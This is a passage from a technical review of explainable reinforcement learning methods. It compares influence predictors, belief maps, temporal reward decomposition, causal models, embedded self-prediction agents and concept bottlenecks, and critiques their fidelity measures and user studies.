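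None of these tests changed anything to see how the agent would respond. Overwriting a predictor would not affect the agent, which never reads it, but the researchers could have changed the surroundings. They suggest that a user who learns that the agent avoids stairs could block the stairs off. If the explanation is right, the agent should then be more likely to take that route. This prediction could turn out to be false, so checking it would test the explanation much better than another count of matching actions.

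### What 81 people learned

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also asked 81 people to predict whether the MiniGrid agent would go up or down in three episodes. They rigged the first episode by choosing the dangerous shape after each person had guessed, so that everyone's first guess was wrong. The same shape stayed dangerous in the other two episodes.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
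| Influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Each group had only about 20 people. The advantage of the influence explanations over no explanation was statistically significant, but their advantages over Q-values and heat maps were not. People found the influence explanations significantly easier to understand than Q-values or heat maps, and more complete and satisfying than heat maps. They had the highest average rating on every question except the one about trust.

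The influence explanations also had the advantage of naming the danger, for example "dangerous blue obstacles", which the Q-values and heat maps did not do. Someone who knew only which shape was dangerous could predict what most agents trained to reach the goal would do. The study therefore can't separate what people learned about the agent from what they learned about the room.

A second study, with 96 people, used the game Crafter. The researchers replaced its pictures, showing zombies as ducks, for instance, so that nobody could rely on their knowledge of Minecraft. They report that the explanations helped people again. But in the prediction task, the correct option was the one linked to the highest influence value. People could score well by learning what the predictors had computed, so their answers are weak evidence that the predictors were right about the agent.

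### Fidelity scores

Side models can avoid the problem of the imaginary agent that runs for the stairs. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) trains two critics for an agent whose policy is already fixed. One estimates future reward from the task, and the other estimates the risk of future safety violations, such as collisions. Both estimates are for an agent that keeps following its own policy. For a robot that never slips, a correct risk critic would estimate zero risk beside the stairs.

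xSRL combines these critics with a summary of the agent's behaviour. It groups similar states into clusters and draws a graph with arrows for the actions that lead from one cluster to another. Each cluster shows the average expected reward and risk of its states. Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They also attacked the agent by forcing harmful actions on it in risky states, and tried three methods of making it safer, called AdvExRL, RRL-MF and SQRL. Each graph received several fidelity scores, based on about 2,000 steps of behaviour.

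| Agent | Actions matched | Error in risk | Error in task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The action score is the share of steps at which the agent did what the graph predicted. It mostly measures how much detail the graph loses by treating many states as one. The errors measure how far the graph's reward and risk estimates are from those for the agent's policy, on a normalized scale. Shefin and colleagues summarise their results as a risk error below 33.5%, even under attack, but that is true only of the AdvExRL agent. The original agent's risk error was 44.5% without any attack.

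Another of their scores shows why agreement should be compared with a baseline. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each add a safety policy that can take over from the task policy, and the graph labels each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision". The labels were right 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF and 59.2% for AdvExRL. But RRL-MF's task policy took most of the actions, so a graph that labelled everything a task decision would also have scored well.

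In the patched agents, a side model can also act as part of the agent. Shefin and colleagues use the risk critic as a shield. If its estimate for the agent's intended action exceeds a threshold, the program replaces that action with one from the safety policy. The critic is therefore on the causal path, because raising its estimate can change what the agent does next. On a single step, "the estimated risk was too high" is a true account of why the safety policy took over, but it doesn't explain why the task policy proposed the risky action.

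In a study with 270 people, adding the two critics' values to the graph made only a modest difference. For agents with a safety method, people answered 77.4% of questions about the agent's behaviour correctly with the values and 73.7% with the graph alone. For agents under attack without a safety method, people answered 60.4% correctly in both cases.

### Running the policy on edited states

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they change something and then observe the agent. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, contains three Crafter policies with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and the third receives a penalty for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios has a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe and not a sword. The explanations are texts, most of them written by a language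 model.

To score an explanation, the program uses another run of a language model to generate five tests from it. Each test consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state, and the action the agent should take after that change if the claim is true. For example, if the explanation is that the agent is making a pickaxe to mine nearby iron, a test might remove the iron, and the agent should then do something else. The program then runs the real policy on each edited state. The score is the share of tests in which the policy takes the predicted action.

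Most explanations did badly. A language model with no access to the policy scored 0.14. A system that could use several explanation tools in a fixed sequence scored 0.17. The best existing method, a dashboard that displays the tools' raw output, scored 0.20. All the language-model explanations were still fluent and relevant, averaging at least 0.96 out of 1 on each measure.

Kim and colleagues then added a checking step called Faithful Agentic XAI, or FAX. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests doubtful ones by editing the state or by searching for a change that would alter the agent's decision. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. FAX scored 0.46, but only 0.18 when the researchers replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft and revise it. The improvement therefore came from testing the claims on the policy, since giving the language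 model another chance to revise did not help on its own.

A score of 0.46 means that the policy took the predicted action in 46% of the tests that the statements suggested, not that 46% of the statements were true. Different explanations lead to different tests, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier ones. FAX also makes extra queries to the policy before it answers, and Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a system that makes the same number of queries without aiming them at particular claims. They also did not test whether the explanations help people.

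A true explanation can also fail a test. Suppose the delivery robot avoids a corridor because it has both a staircase and a wet floor, either of which would be enough on its own. Removing the staircase would not change the robot's route, so the explanation "it is avoiding the stairs" would fail the test, even though the stairs are one of its reasons.

In another experiment, the same researchers showed how an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without any information about that model. They used classifiers that predicted diabetes, repeat offending and credit risk from rows of data. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74 on average, slightly more than FAX's 0.70. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The language model could guess that high blood glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes, because nearly any sensible classifier would learn this. When the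 researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, the language model's average fell, while FAX stayed at about 0.7.

Crafter makes such guesses harder because its three policies have different goals. In one case, two of them took the same action in the same state for different reasons. A useful extra check would be to score each explanation on a policy it wasn't written for. If "it is avoiding the stairs" predicts the behavior of every robot in the building equally well, it contains little information about the one the user asked about.

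### Why the measures disagree

Tests of an explanation's faithfulness can give opposite results even when they all alter the model's input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for three common measures of faithfulness, applied to explanations that score or select input features.

Their example is a model with four input features, A, B, C and D, that outputs a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The features also interact, so the score is only 1 with just A and B present, 7 with just B and C, and 6 with just C and D.

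Three explanations assign different importance scores to features A, B, C and D. The first gives their exact individual effects, 12, 3, 2 and 1, so its top two features are A and B. The second gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, so its top two are B and C. The third gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its top two are C and D.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
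|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between an explanation's numbers and the real effects of removing each feature. The A-and-B explanation has every number right, so its infidelity is 0. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only the top two features remain. Keeping only A and B reduces the score from 20 to 1, a drop of 19, so the same explanation ranks last on this measure. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the top two features are removed. Removing C and D leaves only A and B, so the score again drops by 19, and the C-and-D explanation ranks first.

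All the numbers are exact, so there is no measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims. "These features matter" can mean that the output depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it on their own. Importance scores can also be read as predictions of what will happen when each feature changes. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but people can't check its accuracy until they decide what it means.

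Their proof covers only scores and selections of input features, but influence predictors raise a similar problem. In Crafter, the predictors do very well at breaking down the critic's forecast but considerably worse at predicting the actor's next move. A building manager deciding whether to put a gate across the stairs needs to know whether the robot would then change its route, and neither the 3.13% error nor the 73.35% agreement measures that.

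## Predicting the future the agent expects

An influence predictor shows how soon an agent could fall, whatever its policy. Yau and colleagues wanted to show the future that the agent's Q-values are based on. For each state and action, their belief map lists how often the agent expects to visit every state afterwards and what it expects to do there. The map discounts later visits the same way a Q-value discounts later rewards.

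### Keeping a record of expected visits

Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, a second update changes the matching part of the map:

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*)]

H(s, a) is the list of expected visits after action a in state s. 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the agent's current visit and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards.

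Suppose the delivery robot leaves the junction, reaches the customer's door and delivers for 100 points. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at zero. After the first trip, delivering at the door has a value of 50, and the door's map contains 0.5 deliveries. On the second trip, the value of leaving the junction rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 50, or 22.5, and the junction's map contains 0.225 deliveries. Multiplying 0.225 by 100 points gives the same value, 22.5.

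Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if the agent stores its values in a table and both tables start at zero. Let R be the list of rewards, and let H·R mean "multiply each expected visit by its reward and add up the results". At the start, H·R and Q are both zero. Now suppose they are equal everywhere before some update. Afterwards,

H(s, a)·R = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*)]

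and the right-hand side is exactly what Q-learning puts in its own table. The two are therefore equal after every update. (The printed proof drops a γ on one line, but the result stands.) The reward must depend only on the state and action, and the map must use the same next action as the Q-value.

When Q-values are stored in a table, the map also shows exactly how each reward contributed to the value. If the reward for a delivery had been 10 points higher, and the robot had made the same moves and choices in training, the junction's value would have been 2.25 points higher (0.225 × 10). A robot that acts by comparing Q-values is acting on the quantity that the map breaks down. But it doesn't use the map itself, so deleting or editing the map would not change its route.

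### What Q-values leave out

Yau and colleagues argue that no method applied after training can, in general, recover these expectations. Their example is an agent with two equally good routes. The agent first moves from a starting point to one of two places, with no reward for that move. In one place, going up earns 2 points and going down earns 1, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Without discounting, both first moves are therefore worth 2.

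That conclusion is broader than the example supports. Someone who has the whole Q-table and knows where each move leads can see that the agent will go up in one place and down in the other. The only move they can't predict is the one at the start, where the values are tied and the agent's program must break the tie somehow. The table doesn't show the experience behind each number, but someone with a complete log of the training moves could rebuild the map by running the same updates again.

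A neural network can also contain more information about the future than its Q-values do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a trained agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has a memory but no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained linear classifiers that used that memory to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board.

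Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's memory in levels they had built with a short and a long solution. They added the classifiers' patterns for avoiding the short route and starting on the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For routes along which it pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer redirected the box only 56.2% of the time. The case that this forecast, which they recovered after training, helps cause the agent's actions is much stronger than the case for a belief map.

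Two further analyses of Sokoban agents reached similar conclusions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that affects behaviour and predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced such plans to particular channels of the network's memory, each representing pushing a box in one direction.

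Other agents may not store their expectations in a form that is so easy to use. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. For MuZero, which searches through possible futures before it acts, using its plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. For two agents without an explicit plan, using the network's activations helped only moderately. It did not help predict whether they would step on a blue square that had no effect on the reward, probably because the agents had learned to ignore it. A user who cares about something the reward omits may therefore need a predictor trained for that purpose.

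*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent accepts many different goals and handles long sequences of them well, its policy alone is enough to estimate how its environment works. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its action which one is more achievable. Many such choices together give an estimate of the probability that an action leads to a given state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, with less accurate estimates. Neither result helps with an ordinary Q-learning agent that pursues one fixed reward. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

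The impossibility argument applies to someone who has little besides the Q-values. It is still a good reason to keep a belief map during training, because the map takes few resources for a small table and the information may be hard to recover later.

### Where the guarantee ends

Deep networks start with random weights, so the map and the Q-values do not match initially and the proof fails at its first step. The later steps also fail, because adjusting a network for one state changes its outputs for others. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that a deep agent's map could attribute the wrong intention to it.

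Many wrong deep maps would pass a check that multiplies the map by the rewards and compares the result with the Q-value. One visit to a state worth 2 points and two visits to a state worth 1 point give the same total. States with no reward are a bigger problem, because their entries can take any value without affecting the sum. Suppose the delivery robot earns points only for deliveries and loses them only for falls, and the manager wants to know which corridors it expects to use. A map could show it going through any corridor in the building and still match its Q-values perfectly.

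Comparing the belief map with the agent's actual play would be a stricter test, but a mismatch would not necessarily mean the map is wrong. An agent can have false expectations, which belief maps are supposed to reveal.

### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

The clearest example of a false expectation comes from a simplified game of blackjack, in which the player can only take another card or stop. Yau and colleagues trained one agent thoroughly and another on a small, fixed set of recorded moves. For a hand worth 7 against a dealer showing 5, they compared each agent's map with what happened when they simulated its play. The poorly trained agent's map contained too many hands that went over 21, and the agent tended to stop early. Simulated play would have revealed the early stopping, but the map also showed the reason for it. A table-based map is an exact account of the Q-values, so the excess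 losses in the map did lower the value of taking a card. Retraining the agent on more recorded hands would be a simple way to confirm this.

In cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the maps also differed from simulated play, but for another reason. The researchers had sorted the possible positions, speeds and angles of the cart and pole into 162 groups. The simulation produced the same movement every time it ran from the same start, but the agent could not tell that start from others in the same group, so its map spread over many futures. Someone who saw only the mismatch could have mistaken the effect of this coarse grouping for poor training.

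In the third test, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. At first its map showed several possible routes overlaid, and these narrowed to one as the trip went on. By comparing the maps for the two best actions, the researchers found a case where two routes had equal value. They also trained deep versions for cart-pole and the taxi. The deep taxi maps looked similar to the tabular ones but were noticeably fuzzier.

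These tests are small, and the evidence from the deep versions consists mainly of pictures. The method is also hard to scale, because the map needs an entry for every pairing of a present state and action with a future state and action. Even the coarse cart-pole network had 648 outputs. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

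### When each outcome should arrive

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it cannot show whether the robot expects to pass the stairs on its next move or its tenth. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that shows when the agent expects rewards. It has a separate output for the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one more for all later rewards.

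They illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the outputs are:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The drone adds up each row and takes the route with the higher total, so these outputs affect its choice. Deleting the first coin would cut the down route's total to 2.57, and the drone would go up. Moving a coin's value from one column to another would change the explanation but not the drone's choice. Towers and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained only the total. The network did not learn the right timing, so they gave every output its own target. For example, the reward expected five steps from now should match the reward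 expected four steps from the next state, after discounting.

They applied the method to agents that already played Atari games by training new networks to imitate the old ones and then training them further on the games. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. However, the explanations describe the new agents, and similar scores, or even similar Q-values, do not guarantee that the originals would have made the same moves.

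*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* trains separate predictors for a policy without changing the policy. The predictors can track any event the user chooses, such as refuelling. They build on general value functions, which predict the discounted total of a chosen feature under a given policy, and which Lin and colleagues used to choose actions. Here, each horizon has its own function, so subtracting the five-step total from the six-step total and removing the discount gives the expected outcome at the sixth step. The functions can also learn from exploratory actions, which they need to predict what would follow an action the policy would not choose.

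One test of this involved a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi most likely collecting its passenger after four or five steps and finishing after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger only after about 18 steps. A list of important input features would not have made clear that one unit of fuel changed the taxi's strategy.

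The environment was small enough to calculate the correct probabilities, so the researchers could measure the errors directly. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, but some individual forecasts were far off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest error in forecasting a movement, averaged across ten runs, was 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not. Answers to "why not the other way?" depend on forecasts for actions the policy rejected, so a user who asks about an unusual situation could get a very misleading comparison.

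### Forecasts for a finished controller

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) predicts future rewards for controllers of computer networks. One controller chooses the picture quality of a video stream, and its reward combines quality, changes in quality and interruptions. In two situations with very similar histories, the controller chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. A standard method that ranks input features gave almost the same ranking for both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause interruptions in the first situation but not in the second.

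To train CrystalBox, the researchers replay recorded network conditions, let the fixed controller act, and add up each type of reward that follows. Some replays begin with an exploratory action so that CrystalBox also learns about alternatives. CrystalBox takes the controller's internal features as input, but the controller never uses CrystalBox's output.

Patel and colleagues measure fidelity as the squared error between these predictions and the rewards in replays they kept out of training. CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods that sampled possible futures, for every type of reward and both controllers tested. This is good evidence that CrystalBox predicts the consequences of the controller's actions. But, as with the simulated water tanks, an accurate forecast does not show that the controller chose those actions because of their consequences.

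Patel and colleagues also tried training the predictor together with a controller that manages internet congestion. Giving more weight to the controller brought its performance almost back to normal but made the predictor worse. Giving more weight to the predictor harmed the controller without improving the predictions. They suspect that the predictor struggled because the policy kept changing, and with it the rewards the predictor had to predict. Training the explainer afterwards may work better if the aim is to forecast a finished policy's effects. Belief maps, however, need to be trained alongside the agent because they record what went into its values during training, including mistakes.

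CrystalBox was also used to investigate why a video controller kept lowering the quality when conditions seemed good. Its predictions suggested that the main reason was the penalty for interruptions. With a smaller penalty, the controller lowered the quality less often in such situations. The penalty's share of the explanation also shrank, but reducing its weight would always have that effect. The change in behaviour is better evidence that the explanation had found a real influence on training.

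If a good simulator is available, a learned predictor may be unnecessary. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) repeatedly samples actions from a finished policy and simulates where they lead. This produces a tree of possible futures that shows the order of events, without training an explainer. But the method simulates each sampled action only once from each state, so it could easily miss a fall that happens on one trip in ten. For agents that use Q-values, it also converts those values into probabilities. If the agent always picks the highest value, many branches may then show actions it would never take. Chung and colleagues found that simulation predicted Sokoban agents very well when the simulator was accurate. When the simulator was poor, simulation-based predictions of the agents' moves generally deteriorated more than predictions based on the plans of agents that search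 ahead.

### A causal graph of the game

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's actions through a chain of effects. Its action influence model begins with a graph that a person draws. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, arrows lead from supply depots and barracks to the agent's units, and from there to destroyed enemy units and buildings. During the agent's training, a regression model learns the size of each effect from the agent's recorded moves.

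If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards and compares the two chains. It replies that a depot is "more desirable" because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Most of this answer comes from the graph. Supply depots help an army grow even if the agent builds them out of habit or never builds them. Two agents with opposite strategies could share the same graph, and with enough varied experience they would learn much the same effects. The model, which Madumal and colleagues present as an approximation of the environment's causal structure, describes how actions change the game, not how the policy turns an observation into an action.

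They also used the equations to predict the agent's next action, and were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% for a walking robot. To infer actions from effects, they assumed that the agent would try to follow the best policy and would take the action with the biggest corrective effect, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on that assumption as well as on the graph.

In a study with 120 people, the explanations helped participants predict an agent's actions. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, asked questions about its actions and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

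| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version was not significantly better than either. Without an explanation, people scored barely above the 8 points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

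As in the MiniGrid study, people may have learned more about the game than about this particular agent. The supply depot explanation can be tested more directly. In the example, the agent has one depot, and according to the model it would need three before a barracks became the better choice. Someone could put the trained agent in the same situation with three depots and see what it builds.

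## Making the decision pass through the explanation

A forecast can be accurate without affecting the agent's choice. Lin and colleagues make the choice depend on forecasts of named features by having the agent compute its Q-values from them. They call the design an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model because the agent predicts the results of following its own policy, and these predictions are part of the function that chooses its actions.

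### From named features to an action

The designers begin with a list of features that people understand. For Lunar Lander, these include the spacecraft's distance from the pad, its velocity and tilt, its engine use, and whether it lands safely. One network predicts each feature's discounted future total, or general value function, under the agent's current policy. For quantities without natural categories, such as velocity, the feature is the change at each step, and its total is the change still to come.

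A second network, the combining function C, computes the Q-value from the list of predictions Q_F(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. C can be non-linear. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and C adds up the predictions.

The explanation can only be as informative as the features. If the reward were the only feature, its prediction would already be the Q-value, and C could output it unchanged. The agent might still learn well, but its explanation would be just the Q-value, which the designers were trying to explain.

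### Two updates that depend on each other

The agent stores each move with its reward and feature values, and both networks learn from the stored moves. For a move from s to s′, let a′ be the action with the highest Q-value in s′. Training pushes the two outputs towards these targets:

Q_F(s, a) → F + γ Q_F(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) → r + β Q(s′, a′)

F is the list of feature values on this move, r is the reward, and γ and β are the discount factors for features and reward. The first update changes only the prediction network, and the second changes only C, treating the predictions as fixed inputs. An error in the estimated reward therefore never changes a prediction directly, and the prediction network is trained only to predict accurately.

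The updates are circular because the predictions describe what will happen under the policy, and the policy depends on the predictions. Suppose the delivery robot starts to prefer the long route. Its predictions for earlier junctions assumed the short one, so they are out of date. Correcting them changes the inputs to C, which may reverse the preference. To limit this, the agent calculates the targets with older copies of both networks, which it replaces every K updates or adjusts gradually.

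Lin and colleagues prove that learning converges when the agent uses tables. Predictions can take any value, so a rule sorts similar lists of predictions into a finite number of cells, and C stores one value for each cell. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, the theorem needs two conditions on the features and cells:

- A small enough change in the predictions must not move them to a different cell.
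- If two state-action pairs share a cell after one full update of their predictions, the Q-learning update must give them the same value.

A robot that predicted only the number of moves until delivery would break the second condition, because a six-move route past the stairs and a six-move route around them would share a cell even though one is worth less.

If the conditions hold and K is large enough, the policy converges to the best one with probability 1, and the predictions get as close as required to their true values. The targets stay fixed between replacements of the older copies, so the predictions settle. Once they have nearly settled, they stop moving between cells, and C can settle too. Each interval then works like one slightly inaccurate step of value iteration, a standard method that updates all the values at once. After enough sufficiently accurate steps, the policy is optimal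 and stops changing, so the future being predicted is fixed too. The result does not cover neural networks, and whether it holds for K = 1 is an open problem.

Even meaningful features can be too few to support a good policy. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies policies that see only a set of yes-or-no concepts, and shows that the best such policy falls short of the optimal value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest difference in Q-values between states with the same concept values. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε, so the guarantee is loose unless the concepts separate nearly all the states that matter.

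### Dividing a preference among predictions

When C is non-linear, a person can't explain a choice by comparing predictions alone. Suppose the delivery robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers in a shift but loses all its points if it falls. If we ignore discounting, C multiplies the robot's predictions of how many parcels it will deliver and how likely it is to finish without a fall.

| | Parcels | Chance of no fall | Q-value |
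|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Short route | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Long minus short | −2 | +0.4 | +1.4 |

The first two differences are in different units, and the value of an extra parcel depends on the chance of a fall. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, a method developed for scoring a model's input features. They start from the predictions for the rejected action, X_b, and move in a straight line to those for the chosen action, X_a. Along the way they average the slope of C with respect to each prediction:

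θ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (X_b + t(X_a − X_b)) dt

Prediction i contributes θ_i times the difference in that prediction. For the robot, the slope with respect to parcels is the chance of no fall, which averages 0.7 between 0.5 and 0.9. The slope with respect to safety is the number of parcels, which averages 7. Parcels therefore contribute −2 × 0.7 = −1.4, and safety contributes 0.4 × 7 = +2.8. These add up to 1.4, which is the difference between the Q-values.

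The parts always add up to C(X_a) − C(X_b). By the chain rule, the rate at which C changes along the line is the sum of each slope times the difference in that prediction, and integrating this rate from X_b to X_a gives the total change in C. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 30 steps, which introduces a small error.

However, an exact sum doesn't determine a single correct division. If the robot's predictions changed one at a time, with parcels first, the contributions would be −1.0 and +2.4. With safety first, they would be −1.8 and +3.2. Both pairs also add up to 1.4. Integrated gradients give the midpoint here because they use a straight-line path.

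The minimal sufficient explanation can also be computed from contributions instead of reward differences. For the robot, safety alone is sufficient because its contribution of 2.8 exceeds 1.4.

But "sufficient" has a weaker meaning when C is non-linear. Suppose a robot earns one point only if it has the parcel and the customer's door is open. One action guarantees both but carries an energy penalty of 0.4 points, and the other achieves neither and has no penalty. Integrated gradients credit the parcel and the door with 0.5 each. Either one exceeds 0.4, so the minimal sufficient explanation contains only one of them. Yet a robot with the parcel and a closed door would earn nothing and lose 0.4 points, so the parcel alone would not have produced the choice.

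### Performance and two bad decisions

Making decisions depend on named predictions hurt the agents' performance little or not at all in three games. Lin and colleagues averaged ten training runs and compared ESP with two ordinary Q-learning agents. One had the same two-part network but was not trained on features, and the other connected the second network directly to the game's input. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents reached statistically indistinguishable final scores after about the same amount of experience.

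The third game, Tug of War, is a two-player strategy game that the researchers built in StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, players buy buildings that produce soldiers for the top or bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. An ESP agent with 17 features, such as the damage each type of soldier will do to each base, consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and was more stable than a version with 131 features. The ordinary agent with the same two-part network consistently failed to learn when it had to pass everything through 17 numbers. The ESP agent had the same bottleneck, so training on named features probably helped it pass useful information through.

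To measure the predictions' accuracy, the researchers simulated the agent's policy after every possible action in a set of test states. In all three games the mean squared error was small by the end of training. In Cart Pole the error started low, because an untrained agent fails at once and its future is easy to predict, then rose sharply before falling. But the test states came from the agent's own play, so a small error is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate in situations the agent rarely meets.

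Many explanations matched common sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing, and the minimal sufficient explanation contained only velocity. It also preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have worsened the rotation, and for that preference the prediction of a safe landing was sufficient.

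Two other explanations exposed poor decisions. In Cart Pole, the cart was near the right edge of the track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushed left, and the explanation gave the edge as the main reason. The researchers then multiplied every number in the state by −1, which put the cart near the left edge, moving left. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again. This time the only reason given was keeping the pole upright, so the edge had too little weight. The mistake was visible without an explanation, but the explanation suggested a cause. The researchers suspect that the agent had seldom been near the left edge and recommend more training there, which would also test their diagnosis.

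In Tug of War, an ESP agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large force was attacking its bottom base, and it had 1,500 minerals, enough for a proper defence. It bought one building and lost. This choice scored higher than a stronger defence mainly because of the damage the agent predicted its soldiers would later do in the top lane. The agent also predicted that the stronger defence would protect the bottom base, but C gave more weight to the attack. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training. Simulating the rest of the game after each purchase would help show whether the predictions were wrong or C weighted them badly.

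### What a sound explanation leaves open

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the differences between predictions, multiplied by their weights, add up to the difference between the Q-values. By this definition, an explanation of the delivery robot's choice could ignore parcels and still be sound, because a weight of 0 on parcels and 3.5 on safety also gives 1.4. Integrated gradients avoid this particular mistake because their weights come from the slopes of C. The agent's design is therefore stronger evidence for these explanations than soundness is, because it puts the predictions on the causal path to the decision.

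The predictions can still be wrong. The Tug of War agent with 131 features sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. C used those impossible numbers like any others, so an explanation that included them could accurately describe the decision but mislead readers about what would happen.

The predictions may need explaining too. If the delivery robot has learned to predict a fall whenever it sees red carpet, that prediction really does make it choose the long route. But the explanation would not tell a user about the carpet, because it starts from the prediction and does not show how the network produced it.

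### More information than the name suggests

A related design, the concept bottleneck, makes the policy act on named facts about the present instead of predictions of the future. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) writes the policy as π(s) = f(g(s)), where the network g estimates concepts, such as whether a door is open, and f chooses an action from those estimates alone.

Suppose a robot's estimate that the door is open is 0.91 when the customer is on the left and 0.93 when the customer is on the right. A person would read "open" both times, but f could use the difference to decide which way to turn. Researchers call this leakage. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it occurs when the learned representation contains information outside the set of concepts. Most research on leakage concerns classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the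 Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it label a picture as male. Leakage is easy to miss because it need not lower a model's performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that checking the concepts' accuracy isn't enough to rule it out, because an accurate estimate may still draw on information unrelated to the concept.

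The training method affects how much information leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that reducing the weight on concept accuracy from 1 to 0.01 made a concept a very strong predictor of both the final answer and another concept. Training the concepts separately and rounding them to yes or no before the next step prevented leakage.

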